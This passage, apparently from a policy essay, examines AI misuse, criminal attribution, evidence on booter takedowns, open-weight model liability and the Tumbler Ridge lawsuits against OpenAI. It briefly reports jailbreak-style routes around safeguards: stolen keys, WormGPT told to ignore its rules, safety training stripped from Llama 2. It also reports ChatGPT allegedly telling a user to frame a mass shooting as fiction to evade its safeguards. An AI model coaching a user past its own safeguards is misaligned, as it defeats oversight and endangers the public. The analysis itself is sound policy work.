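Companies fill in the gaps with information from other sources. OpenAI (2025) linked several accounts that had worked on malware to Russian-speaking criminals because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. One operator seemed to be running several accounts through intermediary servers that hid his location. Google is unusually well placed to do this because it owns both the Gemini models and Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both and describes a shift towards industrial-scale use of AI in attacks. Google also reported finding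 an attack that it believes criminals developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw, and it may have stopped them before they could use the attack widely.

These reports are selective. Anthropic says that its published cases are its most notable ones, not typical misuse, and all three companies have an interest in showing that they catch offenders. The reports are therefore poor evidence of how often investigators identify an account's user, though they are good evidence of what investigators can find out about a particular account.

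### Whether AI makes attribution harder

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's investigators conclude that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Investigators used to assume that a long campaign against many organisations, with custom tools, needed a skilled team and probably a government. In these cases, a lone political hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator all ran such campaigns with Claude's help.

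Investigators often judge attackers by the number of distinct techniques they use. Among the 832 banned accounts, the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, a difference too small to tell the two groups apart.

Investigators also recognise attackers by their malware, and AI is making that harder too. One group in the September report, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected, and code that keeps changing is harder to link to the group using it.

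These changes probably matter more to intelligence agencies than to fraud detectives. An attack's sophistication and malware help analysts judge whether a foreign government was responsible, and a government may respond on that basis without naming an individual. Fraud detectives have to identify a particular person, which they could never do from an attack's sophistication.

Stolen access makes it harder for investigators to identify AI misusers. Businesses connect their software to an AI model with an API key, a code that identifies the customer for billing. Thieves find these keys in public code and mobile apps, or take them from companies they have hacked. A stolen key gives an attacker free use of the model and makes the activity look like the owner's.

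The political hacker in Anthropic's report, a French speaker who attacked European parties and media organisations, used only stolen keys for a month. He built a tool that switched between them, so his requests mixed with the real customers' requests. Another criminal used one stolen key for about three weeks. An investigator who asked the provider for the customer's name in such a case would get the victim's, much as Lin's imaginary investigators ended up with Karen. The provider might still find the thief through his network addresses, but he can hide those too.

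Identity checks face a similar attack. A Russian-speaking group sent people to a fake verification page that passed everything the victims entered to the real one. When a victim completed the genuine check, the group took over the verified session and kept copies of the documents. Investigators relying on that know-your-customer check would have found the victim rather than the group. The group also used software to get past identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, and saved the resulting accounts for later use.

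However, using AI also creates evidence. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations had its AI agents save target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next. A prosecutor who obtained those files would have a record of the whole campaign. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a security company.

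Criminals who are skilled with AI can still be indiscreet. A French-speaking criminal who called himself "frkoo" set up a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords. But he exposed the address of one of his servers and the access codes for several of his Telegram bots, and he ran a shop for stolen payment cards under a web address imitating the French national police.

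Brundage and colleagues forecast in 2018 that AI would make attackers harder to identify. This has come true for attackers who take care to hide. For careless offenders, AI may have made little difference, or may even have left more evidence for investigators to find. Nobody has counted how many offenders are in each group, so the effect on the overall enforcement rate is unknown.

### How investigators found the people they charged

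Prosecutors have charged people over most of the common kinds of AI misuse. In these cases, investigators seldom identified the person charged through the AI system.

In cases involving sexual images, the lead usually came from a victim, a platform or an undercover officer. James Strahler's targets included former partners, who knew him. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children, after Instagram reported his account for distributing them. The same year, a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, some of them made to order. He had offered his services in an online chat to an undercover police officer.

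Anderegg and Nelson were both found because they shared the images they had made. Someone who makes such images with an open-weight model and never shares them gives nobody a reason to investigate.

Fraud leaves a different kind of trail, because someone has to receive the money. In 2024, prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having bots play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. The organisation that distributes some of those royalties had become suspicious and stopped paying him the year before. Unlike David Sanchez's victims, it knew whom it was paying.

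Ordinary records helped police identify a suspect in a voice-cloning case. In January 2024, a recording circulated in which the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Detectives found that the email account used to send it had a recovery phone number belonging to the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, and that he had used the school's network to look for AI tools. He accepted a plea deal in 2025 and received four months in jail.

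The same month, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Investigators traced the calls through the phone companies, and a magician told reporters that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him to make the recording. Kramer admitted he was behind the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge in June 2025.

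Prosecutions for hacking with AI are harder to find. In 2024, a Tokyo court gave a suspended sentence to Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no technical training who had used chatbots to write a program resembling ransomware. Police found the program on his devices after arresting him for obtaining a SIM card with false identity documents. In December 2025, US prosecutors charged the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter over the deletion of about 96 government databases, minutes after the contractor they worked for had fired them. According to the indictment, one of them then asked an AI tool how to clear the system's logs. The brothers were already obvious suspects, but the question may help prove intent.

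The defendants in these cases mostly worked under their own names, in the same country as the police who arrested them, and several were known to the people they harmed. By contrast, the operators Anthropic describes in its reports used stolen keys to hide their identities or worked from countries unlikely to extradite them. Companies have closed many of those operators' accounts, but this seldom leads to a trial.

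## Whether enforcement reduces online crime or moves it

After police seize a criminal's website or a company closes his account, he may give up or return the next day under another name. Researchers can seldom tell which, because nobody counts most online crime. One exception is the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, mostly to young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. Buying an attack is illegal in most countries. Like many people who misuse AI, booter customers pay a small fee for something they could not do themselves.

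### Counting the attacks

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) uses two sets of records to measure what happened after police action. The first comes from decoys. Many booters bounce their traffic off badly configured computers, so researchers set up decoy computers for attackers to try to use, and from 2014 these logged the target of each attempt. The second set is the running totals of attacks that booters post on their own websites, presumably as marketing. A booter could invent these totals, but the big drops in attacks they show came at the same times as the drops in the decoys' counts.

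The researchers then modelled the decoys' weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, the model is

log(expected attacks in week t) = constant + 0.010 × t + season + police action

The trend coefficient of 0.010 means that attacks were growing by about 1 percent a week. The season term allows for school holidays, when attacks rise. The last term lowers the prediction for as long as an operation seems to have had an effect. For an FBI operation in December 2018, the last term was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 ≈ 0.675, attacks ran about 32 percent below the level that trend and season predicted.

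| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Arrests and seizure of Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attacks, and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

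Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell below the predicted level, then matched those periods to events in the news. About a dozen such events occurred in under three years, so an unrelated dip would often have happened close to one. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser arrests, for example, attacks fell in the US and much of Europe but did not fall significantly in Russia, which rarely extradites anyone.

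### Arrests and sentences

The largest drop in the table came around the time of a sentencing, but the researchers doubt that the sentence caused it, because other things were disrupting the market then. A follow-up paper by Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, examined 45 arrests in five campaigns. Three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, produced no significant change in the number of attacks.

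After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell by 25 percent, but only for two weeks, according to a follow-up study. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation. The brief drop looks more like disruption than deterrence, because Webstresser was the biggest booter and smaller booters had been reselling its attacks. Its customers lost their accounts and any money in them, and had to find another supplier.

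Two of the four sentencings studied coincided with a significant drop, but longer sentences did not produce bigger drops. Some of the drops were in Poland, France and Russia, where none of the court cases took place. The researchers also interviewed nine booter providers and found no discussion of sentencing in about 1.8 million chat messages. Providers tended to assume that anyone who got caught had made a mistake they themselves would avoid. One user wrote in 2018 that "The FBI has no control over France". Becker's formula also predicts that longer sentences will not deter anyone so sure of escaping arrest.

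### Closing the places where customers shop

The longest-lasting effect in the table followed the closure of a busy section of HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, where booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) advertised. The forum's owner closed the section after an FBI agent phoned to warn him of the legal consequences of keeping it open. Attacks stayed about 30 percent below the predicted level for 13 weeks, and the booter community scattered into small chat groups.

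The closure is the closest thing to gatekeeper liability in these studies. The forum's owner was easy to find and had something to lose, so a threat could deter him even though the booters' customers remained anonymous. The closure disrupted the customers' access rather than deterring them, because it made booters harder to find and compare.

The FBI's operation in December 2018 both reduced online crime and moved it. The seizures closed two of the three largest booters, and some people who ran the attack servers left the business. One told researchers that the risk was no longer worth such tedious work. The operation therefore deterred some of the few people on whom most of the smaller booters relied. The largest surviving booter, based outside the United States, then took about 60 percent of the market. In March 2019 one of the closed booters came back under a similar name, and attacks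 began to increase again.

Payment companies can have a similar effect. When PayPal closed the accounts of booters, the booter vDOS began taking Bitcoin, but only 11 percent of the customers who had paid it through PayPal switched. This shows how much customers dislike inconvenience, but it doesn't measure how many stopped buying attacks, because some may have gone to a booter that still took ordinary payments.

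### Warnings

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people aged 16 to 24 in the UK searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts said that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising throughout 2017, stopped rising, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Booter customers often attack opponents in online games, which usually match players within a country, so the target's location is a fair guide to the attacker's. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets started to grow again within a few months of its end.

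The American comparison makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, but it still comes from one campaign in one country. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed, short-term effects.

Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts made people recalculate their risk of arrest. They think the adverts mostly corrected a common belief among booter users that buying an attack is legal and harmless. If so, the law worked through people's sense of right and wrong. But a police message that appears during the search also suggests that somebody is watching. An NCA officer compared the message to a police car passing a burglar on his way to his first job, which is close to Nagin's idea of the police as sentinels.

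Experiments with warning banners isolate the effect of legal threats better. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), the criminologist David Maimon and his colleagues set up computers for hackers to break into. Some showed intruders a warning about monitoring and legal penalties, and others showed no warning. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. The warning shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or come back less often. The computers did not otherwise differ, so the effect was deterrence. It was modest, since people who have broken into a computer are more committed than a teenager searching Google.

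An AI provider could copy the cheaper of these methods at almost no cost. When someone asks an image tool to undress a classmate in a photograph, the provider could include a warning in the refusal that making or sharing such images may be a crime and that the company keeps a record of requests. This would probably do little to deter a professional, who expects the company to keep records and is using a stolen account.

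### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 the FBI, the NCA and the Dutch police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters (DDoS-for-hire sites), about half of those operating at the time, and prosecutors charged six people in the United States. In May 2023 they seized another 13 domains. The NCA also ran fake booters and told people who registered that they had reached the police.

Vu and colleagues could track what followed unusually well because visitors to the seized sites landed on a page the researchers hosted. They combined these visits with four sets of attack records: two from networks of decoys, one from the security company Netscout and one from 207 booters' own totals.

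Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Their new sites looked much like the old ones but drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. In May the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back, typically within two days. The operators who had not quit after December were the most determined and were better prepared.

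All four sets of records showed a significant drop in attacks after the December takedown. The researchers' regression estimates of the drop ranged from about 13 percent in booters' own totals to about 43 percent in one decoy network. Attacks recovered within about six weeks. Some of the drop may have been unrelated to the takedown, since two of the four sets also showed a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The seizures in May had no measurable effect.

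A 30 percent drop in attacks that lasts six weeks prevents about as many as closing the whole market for 13 days would. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, argues that a short disruption is still useful during school holidays, when attacks peak. A site is also harder to run as a business when customers expect it to disappear.

The number of attacks recovered even though the seized booters permanently lost most of their visitors. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both operations, and new small ones opened. Some customers may also have moved to other kinds of attack.

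Enforcement also had some deterrent effect. On HackForums, fewer people claimed that booting was legal or that the police ignored it, and more mentioned the risk of arrest. One operator put his source code up for sale, and another message asked for freelance programming work. The fake booters attracted about four times as many visits per site as the seized or revived ones, though for only about a week. They gave customers a reason to suspect that any new booter belonged to the police.

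Very few customers tried to hide their identities. The researchers detected proxies or similar tools in only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites, and no visits through Tor, which hides users' addresses. Police could therefore have traced many of these people if they had had the time, though each had committed only a minor offence.

### Operation PowerOFF in 2026

Police have since used what they learn about minor offenders to warn them without arresting them. In April 2026, 21 countries took part in a new round of Operation PowerOFF, the international campaign against booters. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports four arrests, 53 domain takedowns and more than 75,000 warning messages to users whom police had identified from seized data. That data covered three million accounts, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026), though one person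 can have several. The campaign also placed search adverts aimed at young people and removed booters' addresses from search results, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026).

Unlike a news report about someone else's arrest, an email from the police tells recipients that they are no longer anonymous. If one recipient in ten stopped, that would be 7,500 people, far more than the courts could prosecute. The former booter provider whom Collier and colleagues interviewed had quit after such a message, and he thought many young people would treat it as "a second chance".

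Operators have been harder to deter. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter that had lost another domain in 2022 and had reportedly gained more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). The department says it has charged 12 people over such services in eight years and seized more than 100 domains.

*Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that denial-of-service attacks are becoming less frequent, partly because of law enforcement, but more intense, as criminals use huge networks of hijacked devices and cloud servers. This could happen if casual customers left and skilled attackers stayed, though other changes could produce the same pattern. Total harm may not have fallen. If the number of attacks drops by 40 percent and the average attack does twice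 as much damage, total damage rises by 20 percent.

### Attacks that moved to other countries

Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied displacement between countries. They used records of denial-of-service attacks on 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, and asked what happened when a country began to enforce the Budapest Convention.

A university summary of the study (HKUST, 2017) reports that attacks fell by an average of 11.8 percent in countries that enforced the treaty, and by as much as 68.7 percent in those that enforced it without reservations. Attacks did not fall in countries that reserved the right to withhold some cooperation, particularly those with a reservation about preserving stored data for foreign police. Attacks on countries outside the treaty rose. The study concludes that enforcement by only some countries has an effect on cybercrime that is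 "ambiguous at best".

*Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009) used data on 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and found that joining the Convention on Cybercrime reduced attacks originating in a country by about 16 to 25 percent.

A treaty does not shut down any servers, so if it caused these reductions, it probably did so mainly by making attackers think they were more likely to get caught. But governments choose when to join, and a country that ratifies a cybercrime treaty may be hiring investigators and improving its security at the same time, either of which could reduce attacks. The result on stored data supports the idea that evidence-sharing makes a difference, but it dates from a time when the internet had far fewer users and there were no AI tools.

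### LockBit

Booters are a small business run largely by amateurs, while LockBit was the world's most active ransomware group when police struck it in February 2024. Its core members wrote software that locks a victim's files and rented it to other criminals, called affiliates, who carried out the attacks and shared the ransoms with the group.

In Operation Cronos, the NCA, the FBI and their partners took over LockBit's servers and obtained keys to unlock victims' files. They used the group's website to publish what they had found, including evidence that LockBit had kept the data of victims who had paid to have it deleted. Police arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, but LockBit was back online about a week later.

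In May 2024 US prosecutors named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the leader of the ransomware group LockBit, but he was in Russia, out of their reach. The UK's National Crime Agency said that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 percent and its active affiliates from 194 to 69. Those figures come from the agency that led the operation against LockBit, and affiliates who leave one group can join another. A newer group, RansomHub, grew quickly that year. Still, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments to all groups fell by about a third in 2024, so the affiliates did not carry on elsewhere at the same rate. Victims' growing refusal to pay may also have contributed to the fall.

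The police operation against LockBit was mostly disruption, in which police seized the group's servers and decryption keys and damaged its reputation. They also tried to deter affiliates by showing them personal messages when they logged in, and some affiliates may have left for that reason. LockBit released a new version of its software in 2025, and CircleID's *DNS Spotlight* lists the group among the five most notorious ransomware operations of 2026.

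Police therefore need different approaches for casual and committed offenders. An email or advert from the police costs little and can reach a teenager before he is deeply involved in crime. A group that earns millions can replace its servers in a week, so police have to repeat operations that each take months of work in several countries.

### Where banned AI users can go

If AI companies check identities, keep logs and ban accounts, misusers may move elsewhere, for example to another person's account, as the French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report did with stolen keys. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer keys to get past the safeguards on its AI image service and sold access to others. A court let Microsoft seize the group's website, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft reported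 that some members started blaming each other after the seizure. The lawsuit disrupted the business and frightened some of the people in it, although a judgment against someone in Iran would be hard to collect.

Offenders could also use a provider in another country. Chinese law requires online services to verify who their users are, so a Chinese AI company may know who a fraudster is, but an American detective would struggle to get the name. The booter that took over the market in 2019 also benefited from being abroad.

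A criminal using a foreign or stolen account still sends his requests to a company that could stop him, but one running an open-weight model on his own machine does not.

### What criminals do with open-weight models

The best evidence concerns sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported in 2023 that offenders were making them with open-source image generators on their own computers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons that adapt an image model to produce pictures of a particular person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 percent of the add-ons depicted women. Not every download led to an illegal image, but these users did not need a supervised service.

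The website Civitai hosted many of these add-ons. In May 2025 it banned models of real people, partly because of pressure from payment companies. Within weeks, according to the news site 404 Media, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models. The ban made the files harder to find, just as closing the booter section on HackForums had made booters harder to find, but unpaid volunteers rebuilt the collection.

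The evidence on hacking is thinner. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that asked Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands during an attack, and tentatively attributed it to Russian military hackers. But the malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so a company could have seen the requests. Criminals have also sold chatbots under the name WormGPT since 2023. The security firm Cato Networks found in 2025 that one of two newer versions ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other on Grok, a company-supervised model, with instructions to ignore its rules.

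In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This gap may explain why hackers still use models that providers monitor. Someone who steals a key to use Claude, and risks a ban every time, presumably thinks the free open-weight models are worse. However, nobody knows how many hackers have already switched to models they run privately.

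### Liability for releasing a model's weights

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a negligence claim would depend on what the developer did before the release.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a weak precaution, because users can undo it. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 (*BadLlama*). A more careful developer can test how the model behaves after tampering. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell below the company's threshold for high risk.

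Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered texts about hazardous biology out of a model's training data, and the model still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. Filtering would be much harder for hacking, because the code a model needs to learn programming also teaches it how software breaks.

Even a careless developer can argue that the criminal would have used a different model. This argument is strong if four comparable models were already available, but weak if the developer's model was the first. Suppose a developer releases a model six months before anyone else would have released a comparable one, and criminals use it to do $20 million of extra damage a month. The release has added $120 million of harm, but the developer would pay only where victims could prove which model the criminal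 used. If the criminal ran the model privately, there would be no provider's logs to prove it.

Liability could also move the release of open-weight models to other countries. If American courts made developers pay for every crime committed with these models, some American companies would stop publishing them, while Chinese developers could continue. American criminals would download the Chinese models, and American universities and small businesses would lose domestic ones. This resembles the treaty result, in which enforcement by some countries pushed attacks towards others. A negligence rule is less likely to have this effect than strict liability, because a developer that tested its model properly could still publish it.

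Sites that host model files are easier to reach legally than many developers. Requiring them to remove models made specifically for abuse, such as an add-on for generating nude images of a named woman, would not affect general-purpose models. The Civitai case suggests that offenders would copy some of the files elsewhere, but many users are probably as casual as booter customers and would not search for the copies.

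### What a six-month lag is worth

A gap of six or seven months between closed and open-weight models can prevent harm if defenders use the time. Suppose a new closed model can find a kind of software flaw that earlier models missed, and its developer first gives it only to vetted security teams. If they fix a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, about half will still be vulnerable when an open-weight model catches up after six and a half months (0.9^6.5 ≈ 0.50). If it caught up after one month, 90 percent would still be vulnerable.

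In the months before open-weight models catch up, criminals who want the best tools have to use a service that can watch and ban them. Once they do catch up, the largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so criminals would have to rent servers. The cloud company could check their identity, but the check would eventually become useless as smaller models gained similar abilities.

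The lag between open-weight models and the newest ones does not prevent crimes that people can already commit with older models. A fraudster does not need the newest model to write a convincing fake message from a bank, and people have been making fake nudes with free software for years. For these offences, displacement to open-weight models depends mostly on whether offenders will make the effort, and many won't.

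## Whether liability makes AI companies report misuse or look away

A company that monitors its chatbot can see misuse that the police cannot, and must decide whether to report it. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and closed it, but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

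The offender in this case was identifiable, since OpenAI had linked the conversations to an account eight months before the shooting and the user lived where Canadian police could reach them. It is unclear whether the threat of liability makes a company in that position report the user to police, or discourages other companies from reading conversations.

### The lawsuits over the shooting

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the company required before it would contact the police. She also disclosed that the user had opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police released the user's name.

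By late September, 38 suits over the shooting had been filed in the federal court in San Francisco (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Families filed seven in April, and survivors, including students and school staff, filed thirty more on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the local school board sued on 21 September. They want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school.

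The plaintiffs say that OpenAI was negligent in not warning the police, and that ChatGPT was a defective product that went along with the user's violent thinking. OpenAI admits that it closed the account and told nobody. The province also alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a report to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI denies that a particular executive took part in the decision, according to the Korean lawyer 정 (2026) in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. No court has established who decided against a report, how specific the conversations were, or whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting.

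OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. On 7 December it also asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. It said that ChatGPT had refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post based on TechCrunch's reporting. Those figures help OpenAI rebut the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the user, but they may weaken its argument that it had no duty to warn, since a plaintiff can reply that the software detected something wrong 1,800 times.

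Four days before that motion, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs entirely sealed. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints publicly on 8 December, with redactions for weapons instructions and the names of third parties. She had not yet ruled on where the cases should be heard or whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also reports that the magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, had already published some of the conversations. In one, ChatGPT reportedly advised the user to get round its safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction.

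### A duty borrowed from psychotherapy

The plaintiffs rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student at Berkeley had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her. The court held that when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

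Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court set a limit. A young offender had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, without saying which. The county released him, and he killed a boy. The court found that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not identified a victim. OpenAI draws on this limit in its motion, arguing that a therapist's duty concerns "a readily identifiable person". That argument is weaker if the logs show that the user named her school or her family.

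A therapist has also met the patient and is trained to judge danger, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. But the company has made itself look more like a therapist over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who review flagged conversations and mental health experts who help with the difficult ones. The province's complaint builds on this with a claim of negligent undertaking, which means failing to take care after volunteering to protect others, so a company that had promised nothing would not face that claim.

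Even if there were a duty to warn, the plaintiffs would have to prove that a warning would have made a difference. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist called the police, but that did not save the victim. The Canadian police would have had eight months to act, but the person had described violence and, as far as OpenAI could tell, had no imminent plan.

### What it costs a company to know

정 describes a paradox in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where a company that looked for misuse may carry more responsibility than one that saw nothing. Prodigy faced the same problem with its message boards before Congress passed Section 230.

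The liability rule affects how bad the problem is. Suppose ten users of a chatbot plan attacks in a year, and each attack would do $20 million of harm. A monitoring team would cost $10 million and spot four of the ten. It would report three to the police, who would stop them, and misjudge the fourth. Monitoring would therefore prevent $60 million of harm for $10 million. The table shows what the company itself would pay if victims could always prove their case.

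| Liability rule | Company that does not monitor | Company that monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for threats it actually knew about | $0 | $30 million |
| Liable for threats it should have known about | $60 million | $10–30 million |
| Strictly liable for every attack | $200 million | $150 million |

Under the actual-knowledge rule, a company that monitors for misuse pays for its monitoring team and for any attack it misjudges, and it could avoid both costs by not monitoring. Courts soften this by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Never building a misuse detector probably does not count as a deliberate step.

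If companies are liable for what they should have known, a company that doesn't monitor has to pay for the three attacks that ordinary monitoring would have stopped. Monitoring is then cheaper, and a company that monitors pays for the fourth attack only if its reviewers were careless. But this advantage depends on what victims can prove. Monitoring creates flags and reviewers' notes that a plaintiff can use against the company, while a company that doesn't monitor has few such records. If its victims could prove their case only 40% of the time, not monitoring would cost it $24 million on average, less than the $30 million it might pay if it monitored carelessly.

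Strict liability gives a company a reason to monitor for misuse, since monitoring saves it $50 million even after paying for the team. But it does not give the company a reason to keep records, because a company that deleted every conversation overnight might escape liability. Some companies have good reasons not to keep logs. The Swiss firm Proton, for example, sells its chatbot Lumo to customers who want privacy, on the promise that it does not log conversations.

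Legislators could protect companies from suits over decisions their reviewers made in good faith. In the example, this would cut the monitoring company's bill under the actual-knowledge rule from $30 million to $10 million. A company that didn't monitor would still pay nothing, so the protection would have to come with some minimum duty to monitor.

OpenAI has not behaved as the actual-knowledge row predicts. It monitored users before anyone sued it over Tumbler Ridge, and it now reports more of them to the police. Companies have other reasons to look for misuse, such as their reputation and their staff's consciences. But one very visible company is weak evidence, and a small, little-known provider has less reputation to protect.

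### Two existing duties to report

American law already requires some companies to report their users, and the two main examples went wrong in opposite ways.

Online providers must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. The duty begins when a provider has actual knowledge of the material, and the statute explicitly does not require providers to search for it. Consistent with the table, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, filed about 30 million reports in 2023, while Apple filed 267. Apple had planned to check photographs users uploaded to its cloud storage, but dropped the plan in 2022 after privacy advocates objected. The two companies offer different services, which explains part of the gap. In 2024 Congress raised the fines for failing to report, but they still apply only to material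 a company knows about.

The Fourth Amendment is a reason to leave the search voluntary. It restricts searches by the government, and a company that searches on government orders may count as the government's agent. Courts could then exclude the evidence. A US law ordering AI companies to scan every conversation for violent plans would raise the same problem.

Banks, by contrast, must monitor transactions and file a suspicious-activity report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. A bank that misses money laundering risks a large fine, while filing one more report costs it little. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) models how banks respond to these incentives. In the model, as fines rise, banks report transactions that look less and less suspicious, until investigators learn almost nothing from the reports. He found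 that American data fitted the model, and he proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

Filing more reports can lead to fewer criminals being caught. Suppose investigators can look into 10,000 reports a year and cannot tell in advance which ones concern real money laundering. If banks file 20,000 reports and 2,000 of them do, investigators will find about 1,000 cases. If fear of fines leads banks to file 200,000 reports, of which 3,000 concern real laundering, investigators will find about 150.

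American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. In a 2018 survey of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, the banks' lobby group, the police followed up on a median of 4 percent. The group has an interest in a low figure, and reports that get no follow-up at first can still help a later investigation. Police also receive more reports of child abuse material than they can handle. Researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that officers often could not tell which reports were urgent, partly because platforms left out information.

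AI companies now report both suspected child abuse and possible violence, but in very different numbers. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, up from about 75,000 a year earlier. In the third quarter, it made a little over 200 referrals to the police about possible violence. Software can recognise a known abuse image by comparing it with a list, and possessing the image is already a crime, but a violent conversation is usually legal, and a reviewer has to predict what its author will do.

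### When AI companies call the police

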